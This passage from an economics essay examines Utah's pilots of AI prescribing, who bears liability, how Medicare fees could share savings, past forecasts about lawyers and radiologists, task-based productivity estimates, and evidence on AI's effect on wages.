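Pharmacists also have a claim to this work. Drug Topics (2026), a trade magazine for pharmacists, published an argument that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's AI can't. This is a real safety advantage, and having pharmacists handle renewals would also bring work to pharmacies.

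Public Citizen, a consumer group with no medical fees to protect, supported the board's call for suspension. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected that clinicians remain liable for their mistakes while AI health companies try to avoid the same accountability. Large health systems have been friendlier to the state's experiment, and Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. They employ many of the doctors who now handle refills, so they could gain from handing off that work.

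On this evidence, financial interests predict the behavior of companies and hospital systems reasonably well, and that of the licensing board less well. Some of the signers may require visits for refills, or may worry about what AI will do next. But they gave safety reasons that a doctor with nothing to lose could also have given.

### What the first nine months showed

Between January and September 2026, patients made 2,317 refill requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Even if patients had paid for all 2,317 requests, Doctronic would have collected only $9,268. The pilot's value to the company is the precedent it sets, and perhaps new customers for Doctronic's $39 video visits.

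The low completion rate could mean that the AI is cautious, that patients gave up, or that many asked for drugs it can't renew. If only completed renewals count towards the 250 needed in each group, at most two groups could have reached that number by the end of September.

Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Even with none in 600 renewals, the true rate of adverse events could be as high as about one in 200. Patients may also fail to report a problem or to connect it with the renewal.

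Doctronic's earlier evidence was weaker still. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. Those patients had new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote the study.

The state published its own update after about three months. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the cases where its AI and physicians disagreed as moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found some weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page also says the office did not yet have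 robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure once it knew more about safety.

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let a second company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue initial prescriptions for adults with acne. The AI assesses patients from photographs and a questionnaire. It can prescribe only approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

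ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a three-stage pilot that ends in October 2027. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The state's own description is stricter at the start and looser later. It requires two physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, and allows weekly reviews in the second and monthly ones in the third. Before the second stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a reason to stop. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations, which leaves little room for error.

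Having two physicians spend three minutes each reviewing a prescription would cost Nolla $12, more than two months of a patient's subscription at the lowest price. As with Doctronic, the business makes sense only if most of the review goes away. A dermatologist who would have seen the patient loses a visit. Nolla argues that dermatologists will have more time for complex cases and possible skin cancers. Where patients wait months for an appointment, the dermatologist may lose nothing.

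Utah has also approved refills by August AI and Legion Health, and a pelvic floor therapy programme from Expect Fitness. Whether insurers should ever pay for such services is still undecided. A State of Utah presentation to the board lists reimbursement among the subjects people have asked the AI office to examine.

### Who answers for a mistake

In most of the cases so far, a licensed person stood between the software and whoever paid, and that person's signature made clear who was to blame. Doctronic and Nolla sell directly to patients, so they collect the fee that would have gone to a practice. Every prescription still carries the name of a physician who works for or with the company, even if that physician never saw the request.

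According to the state's FAQ, patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and companies must either carry insurance covering harm from AI or set aside their own money to cover it. Companies also can't use their terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

The physician whose name is on the prescription has more protection. The same FAQ says that licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". But in Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a prescriber who only lends a name to the AI's renewals, with no direct patient contact. An injured patient could still sue, but the state would not discipline the physician for that role alone. This makes it much easier for a company to find a willing physician. It also weakens one of the usual reasons to trust a signature, that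 the signer could lose their licence.

Liability could easily determine whether a $4 renewal is profitable. If a mistake costs $100,000, it has to happen less than once in 25,000 renewals for the expected cost to stay below $4. Doctronic's first nine months are far too short to show whether its error rate is that low. An insurer has to guess, but its premium may be a less biased estimate of the risk than the company's own figures.

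How federal law applies is also uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene against Doctronic, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In January 2025, the Arizona Republican David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in Congress. It would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe if the state allowed it and the FDA had approved the system. Companies might then no longer need to prescribe under a physician's name.

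### What might win consent

Utah has since given its medical board a larger role, through a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals. Doctronic's list also no longer includes butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, or flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The office doesn't say whether the board's letter led to the removals or to the longer review period. But both changes address safety concerns directly, which paying doctors to drop their objections would not have done.

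When workers worry mainly about income, sharing the savings with them can work. In 1960 dockworkers on the American West Coast let employers bring in labour-saving machinery in return for about $5 million a year for early retirement and guaranteed pay. They had a strong union and could stop the ports. Contract attorneys and cytotechnologists have far less bargaining power, so employers have less reason to offer them such a deal.

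Medicare tried a version with licensed professionals in its Acute Care Episode demonstration, which began in 2009. A handful of hospital systems gave Medicare a discount on heart and joint operations. They could pay their surgeons a bonus of up to 25 percent of the usual fee out of what they saved, much of it on cheaper implants. Medicare passed part of its discount on to patients. Its evaluators estimated that Medicare saved $585 per operation, or $319 after extra spending on care following discharge. Every party could therefore gain, though only a few hospitals took part and they had volunteered.

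For AI, Medicare could announce fee cuts years in advance. Suppose a tool saves a practice 80 cents a scan after paying the vendor, and Medicare lowers the fee by another 20 cents each year from the second through the fifth. On one scan a year, the practice keeps 80 cents in the first year and nothing by the fifth, for a total of $2.00. Medicare also saves $2.00 over the five years. A practice that never buys the tool loses $2.00, so it has a reason to buy early.

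Practices kept adopting CAD while Medicare phased in a cut it had announced in 2006, which is somewhat encouraging. The history of doctors' fees in general is a warning. A 1997 law set a formula for them that began to require cuts in 2002. From 2003 Congress stepped in 17 times to prevent further cuts, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. The formula required cuts whether or not doctors had saved any time, so a schedule of cuts tied to a particular tool might be easier to defend. But practices would have years to organise against each cut before it took effect.

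## Forecasts and what happened, 2011 to 2026

Disputes over fees and signature rules involve forecasts about what software will do to a profession. Two well-known forecasts are now old enough to check. In March 2011 the New York Times published a report by John Markoff headlined "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists.

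### Lawyers since 2011

The Times report compared two document reviews. In 1978, five television studios spent more than $2.2 million to examine six million documents for an antitrust case. In January 2011, Blackstone Discovery helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011), a commentary by the linguist Mark Liberman, quotes both figures. The cost per document was about 37 cents in 1978 ($1.25 in 2011 money) and less than 7 cents in 2011.

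The price of review had clearly fallen, but lawyers did not disappear. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* with the same survey's 2024 results, as reported in LawFuel's *Average Lawyer Salary 2026* (2026).

| Employed US lawyers | May 2011 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 570,950 | 747,750 | +31% |
| Mean pay | $130,490 | $182,760 | +40% |
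| Median pay | about $113,300 | $151,160 | +33% |

Consumer prices rose by about 39 percent over the same period, so mean pay barely kept up and the typical lawyer's pay fell slightly behind. The Bureau changed its methods during that time, which makes small differences unreliable.

The survey also leaves out the self-employed and most law firm partners, so some of the growth may come from lawyers moving into salaried jobs. LawFuel's *How Many Lawyers Are in the US?* (2026) counts all active lawyers and shows a rise of only 12 percent between 2011 and 2025. Growth slowed from about 1.5 percent a year before 2016 to 0.5 percent afterwards. Software may have contributed to the slowdown, but far fewer people started law school after 2010, when jobs were scarce. A record 93 percent of the class of 2024 had a job within ten months of graduating.

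Liberman thought in 2011 that the recession explained most of the trouble young lawyers were having, and the recovery since then supports him. But the software mainly replaced hours worked by contract attorneys, who are such a small part of the profession that their work could easily have collapsed without noticeably changing these totals.

### Radiologists since 2016

Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, according to The New Republic. Ten years have now passed, and the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10 percent, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and a fifth of the 7,469 jobs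 on offer in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

The $571,000 comes from a survey by the medical website Medscape. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a mean of $353,960 for May 2023. Its figure leaves out many practice owners. It may also include trainees, since a tenth of the radiologists it counted earned less than $79,760.

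Neither source shows that AI raised radiologists' pay. The population has aged and more people have insurance, so doctors order more scans. Radiologists also take five or six years to train, so anyone who followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have been missing from the workforce by about 2022. The New Republic's writer, who works in the field, knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. If many did, the predictions made the shortage worse, but radiology is still one of the most competitive specialties to enter, so the effect was probably small.

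In May 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he gave two reasons for the mistake. He had pictured radiologists as people who only read scans, because a former student of his who disliked dealing with people had taken that kind of job. Demand is also elastic, so hospitals do more scans if AI makes reading them cheaper. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases.

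His point about elastic demand depends on a falling price. Medicare has not cut its fee for a reading in line with the time AI saves, and patients still pay the usual 20% of that fee. Faster reading could instead have raised volume by letting hospitals work through a backlog, which doesn't require a lower price. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so every additional scan still takes a radiologist's time. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology, but has not replaced its radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

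The economist Joshua Gans heard Hinton's talk and found it compelling at the time. But when he and two colleagues wrote a book about AI, he recalls, they listed what people do with medical images and found five roles that would remain for a while. These roles included choosing which image to take, guiding procedures with live images and overruling the machine. Economists now use lists like this to make forecasts for the whole economy.

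### Building a forecast from tasks

A task-based forecast usually has four steps.

1. List the tasks in each job and estimate how much time each one takes. Most researchers start from O*NET, a US government database of occupations.
2. Decide which tasks AI can speed up.
3. Estimate the time or cost saved on each of those tasks.
4. Weight each saving by the task's share of the economy, and add them up.

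Suppose radiologists spend 60 percent of their time reading scans, 20 percent writing reports and 20 percent on everything else. Suppose also that AI saves a fifth of the reading time, half of the writing time and none of the rest. It would then save 22 percent of their working time. By the Bureau's figures, radiologists together earn about $11.3 billion a year, so the saving would be worth about $2.5 billion a year, or about 0.02 percent of all US wages.

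In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of work, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of that, or 4.6 percent of all work. He took an average labour saving of 27 percent from two experiments, on writing and customer service. Since labour is only part of what a task costs, he put the total cost saving at about 14.4 percent. Multiplying this by 4.6 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over a decade, less than 0.07 percent a year.

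Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a much higher estimate in November 2025. It used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 user conversations would have taken without AI. The average estimated time saving was about 80 percent. Scaled up to the whole economy, that implied an extra 1.8 percent a year in labour productivity, or 1.08 percent a year in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital), the measure Acemoglu used.

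| | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% |
| Labour time saved on that work | 27% | 80% |
| Adoption | Where profitable within ten years | Universal within ten years |
| Gain in total factor productivity | under 0.07% a year | 1.08% a year |

The 11 percent is a rough figure worked back from Anthropic's total, and it shows that most of the sixteenfold gap comes from the size of the saving on each task. Acemoglu's 27 percent is based on early chatbots and is probably too low for current models. Anthropic's 80 percent leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the answer after the conversation ends. It also relies on Claude's estimates of how long work takes. On 1,000 software tasks with known durations, Claude's estimates correlated at 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Anthropic later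 cut its 1.8 percent by about half to account for tasks at which Claude fails, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

### Where saved time stops being a saving

Both forecasts rely on Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by that saving times the activity's share of output. The theorem assumes that prices reflect costs and that the freed labour and equipment move to other uses.

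The service in the first section has a $20 fee and takes six minutes of a practitioner's time at $1 a minute. Acemoglu's 27 percent would free 1.62 minutes, which in the forecast adds $1.62 to national income, less the cost of the software. Anthropic's 80 percent would free 4.8 minutes, and under the forecast's assumptions, the practitioner could now produce five units in the time one used to take. In both cases the freed time has to go to something people want, such as another scan or an hour's work elsewhere.

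The next table shows what can happen instead. The tool again cuts the time from six minutes to four and produces a gain of $1.80 a unit, except in the add-on row, where it saves nothing.

| Eight-hour shift | Units | Price | Total bill | Units per paid hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 80 | $20.00 | $1,600 | 10 |
| Hours move elsewhere and the price falls | 80 | $18.20 | $1,456 | 15 |
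| Fixed fee, more volume | 120 | $20.00 | $2,400 | 15 |
| Fixed fee, salaried staff, same workload | 80 | $20.00 | $1,600 | 10 |
| $5 add-on, no time saved | 80 | $25.00 | $2,000 | 10 |
| Cap of 80 units, staff paid by the hour | 80 | $20.00 | $1,600 | 15 |

The second row is the forecast. With a fixed fee and plenty of patients, the forecast is right about productivity, but spending rises by 50 percent instead of falling by 9 percent. If salaried staff keep the same workload, they have a calmer day, a benefit that no official statistic measures.

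An add-on payment can make a useless tool look productive. Statisticians measure real output by dividing spending by a price index. If they treat an extra $5 on a $20 service as payment for an additional service rather than as a 25 percent price increase, measured output per hour rises by 25 percent, even though the work takes just as long.

Under the cap, output per hour rises by half but total output stays the same, so the economy gains only if the practitioners do something useful with the 2 hours and 40 minutes left in the shift.

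Nikhil Sahni and colleagues estimated that existing AI could cut US health costs by up to $360 billion a year, or about $1,000 per American, without harming quality. *AI’s Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the technical savings are real but that payers are unlikely to see them, because hospitals would lose income if AI eliminated unnecessary care and so are more likely to use it to justify more care at higher prices. It proposes giving patients a share of the savings when they choose a cheaper provider.

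Saving time on one task can also create another. In *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?*, Ercole (2026) used a language model to score health care tasks for how much coordination they need, such as finding information, reaching decisions and checking work. Clinicians' jobs scored 3.35 out of 5 and other health jobs 2.79. Ercole warns that a tool that saves a doctor time may create auditing or liability work for someone else. The scores don't measure how often this happens, but a forecast that adds up tasks one at a time will miss any work created this way.

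### How much reaches workers' pay

The best direct evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can match survey answers to official pay records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, including legal professionals. It compared changes in pay for chatbot users and non-users.

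Chatbot users reported saving 2.8 percent of their working hours on average. If AI cuts the time for a task by 80 percent, as Anthropic estimated, those users were applying it to about 3.5 percent of their work. By June 2024, chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings, and the confidence intervals ruled out an average effect above 1 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. For someone who earns $60,000, the saved time would be worth $1,680 a year, of which $50 to $118 would reach their pay.

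The pay records alone are less precise. They are consistent with a raise of just under 1 percent, which would be about a third of the value of the time saved. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any raise that an employer gave to both.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) updates their earlier study with pay data to December 2024. It again finds no effect on pay, this time ruling out any above 2 percent. The result holds for daily users and for people whose employers invested in the tools. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. That suggests most of the benefit went to employers or their customers, but the study can't show which because its data on firms' finances end in 2022.

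Some workers gained by changing occupation. Chatbot users were more likely to switch, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Most of the additional moves were into jobs such as IT support and office work, which don't require formal credentials. Lawyers and radiologists need a license, so workers can't move into those jobs just by using a chatbot.

American data show a different result for pay. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that after ChatGPT's release, earnings rose in the occupations most exposed to language models, while unemployment did not change. They compared whole occupations, so their method can detect raises that users and non-users share, but it can also pick up the effects of anything else that happened to those occupations after 2022.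 The Danish study has data on who used the tools, which makes it better evidence on whether using them raises pay, but it covers early chatbots and no doctors.

### Which tasks the software takes

Pay may depend less on how much time a tool saves than on which tasks it removes. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson studied four decades of changes in American jobs. Where automation removed the easier tasks, wages rose and employment fell, because fewer people had the skills the remaining work required. Where it removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose as less skilled people moved in. Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. This left accounting clerks with harder problems and higher pay, and inventory clerks with simpler work and lower pay.

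If software clears the obviously normal scans, radiologists will spend their days on difficult ones, and those who can handle them should earn more. Many more people could do the job if software instead becomes best at the difficult scans and leaves people to explain the results to patients. Licensing keeps those people out, so radiologists' pay could stay high, as a rent for their signature, even after the skill that justified it has lost its value.

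In 2022, Dranove and Garthwaite made a similar distinction between kinds of diagnosis. When software can interpret physical information, such as an image or a blood sample, they argued, the physician may no longer be necessary, and the value could go to the owners of the AI, the clinics that use it, or patients. When someone has to get the information by talking with the patient, AI makes that person more productive, and whoever is good at it may capture much of the value. That person could be a nurse practitioner rather than a doctor. Dranove and Garthwaite thought radiologists and pathologists had much to worry about. Radiologists' pay has not borne this out so far, but their argument is about AI that can bypass the physician, which payment rules still prevent for most scans.

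### If nobody has to sign

The Pap smear imagers, mammography CAD and document-ranking software all needed a qualified person to finish the job, so their history can't show what happens when software finishes it alone. Current systems can do much longer tasks without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

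Suppose the $20 service no longer needs a practitioner, and running the software costs 20 cents. The gain is now the full $6.00 labour cost minus 20 cents, or $5.80. The table shows four ways to divide it.

| Market | Payer | Vendor | Practitioner | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee stays at $20, many vendors | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5.80 |
| Fee stays at $20, one vendor | $0 | $5.80 | $0 | $0 |
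| Many vendors, providers compete on price | $5.80 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One vendor sells directly for $19 | $1.00 | $8.80 | $0 | −$4.00 |

As the first row shows, competition among vendors isn't enough to lower the bill. Payers need competition among providers too, or a regulator willing to cut the fee.

In the last row, the vendor deals directly with the payer and pays $10 per unit for equipment and supplies. It makes more than the entire gain because it also takes over the intermediary's profit. A few vendors with similar products might behave like a single vendor, especially if switching systems is expensive. A free model of about the same quality would limit what any of them could charge.

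The zeros for practitioners again assume they can earn the lost $6.00 a unit elsewhere. If their next best job pays half as much, they lose $3.00 a unit, and the net gain to society is $2.80. The other $3.00 is a rent created by the licence, which moves from practitioners to whoever the table shows gaining.

A state could relax the licence requirement instead of abolishing it. It could let nurses sign for the software, which would make the required signature cheaper. It could also keep the requirement only for difficult cases, and practitioners would then handle fewer cases but earn more for each. Utah's pilot programs are an early version of this, since physicians check a shrinking share of the prescriptions.

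### How quickly the rules might give way

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and much of what a doctor or lawyer does is open-ended.

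An episode described by Dranove and Garthwaite supports them. In the 1980s and 1990s, insurers used computer algorithms to decide whether hospital stays were necessary and refused to pay for those that failed the test. Doctors complained that the algorithms left out what doctors knew about their patients, and many states passed laws that made insurers easier to sue. By the early 2000s, insurers had stopped threatening to withhold payment from doctors who departed from the guidelines. The software could do what the insurers wanted, but doctors and politicians wouldn't accept it. Cigna's rapid refusals, described in the previous section, suggest that the doctors' victory was not permanent.

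Others expect AI to become capable enough to overcome such resistance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He has since put more weight on jobs changing and expanding. METR found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Medicare's next efficiency adjustment is due in 2029, roughly 26 months after METR's report. At that rate, task length would double seven times by then, from 27 hours to about 3,500, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Trends like this can stop, but if this one continued, a payment system that revises its assumptions every three years would be badly out of date.

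In radiology, though, hospitals and insurers need a very low error rate and someone to pay for the errors, so completing half of the tasks is far from good enough. Task length is a lesser obstacle, since reading a mammogram takes about a minute and software has been able to attempt it since the 1990s. A better argument for the second view is that the rules govern only what licensed providers may do and bill for. A hospital can't charge Medicare for a scan that no physician has read, but a patient with a copy of the scan can show it to a general-purpose model, and a company can ask one about a contract before it calls a law firm. If enough patients and companies are satisfied with the answer, the licensed service loses customers while its fee and its rules stay the same.
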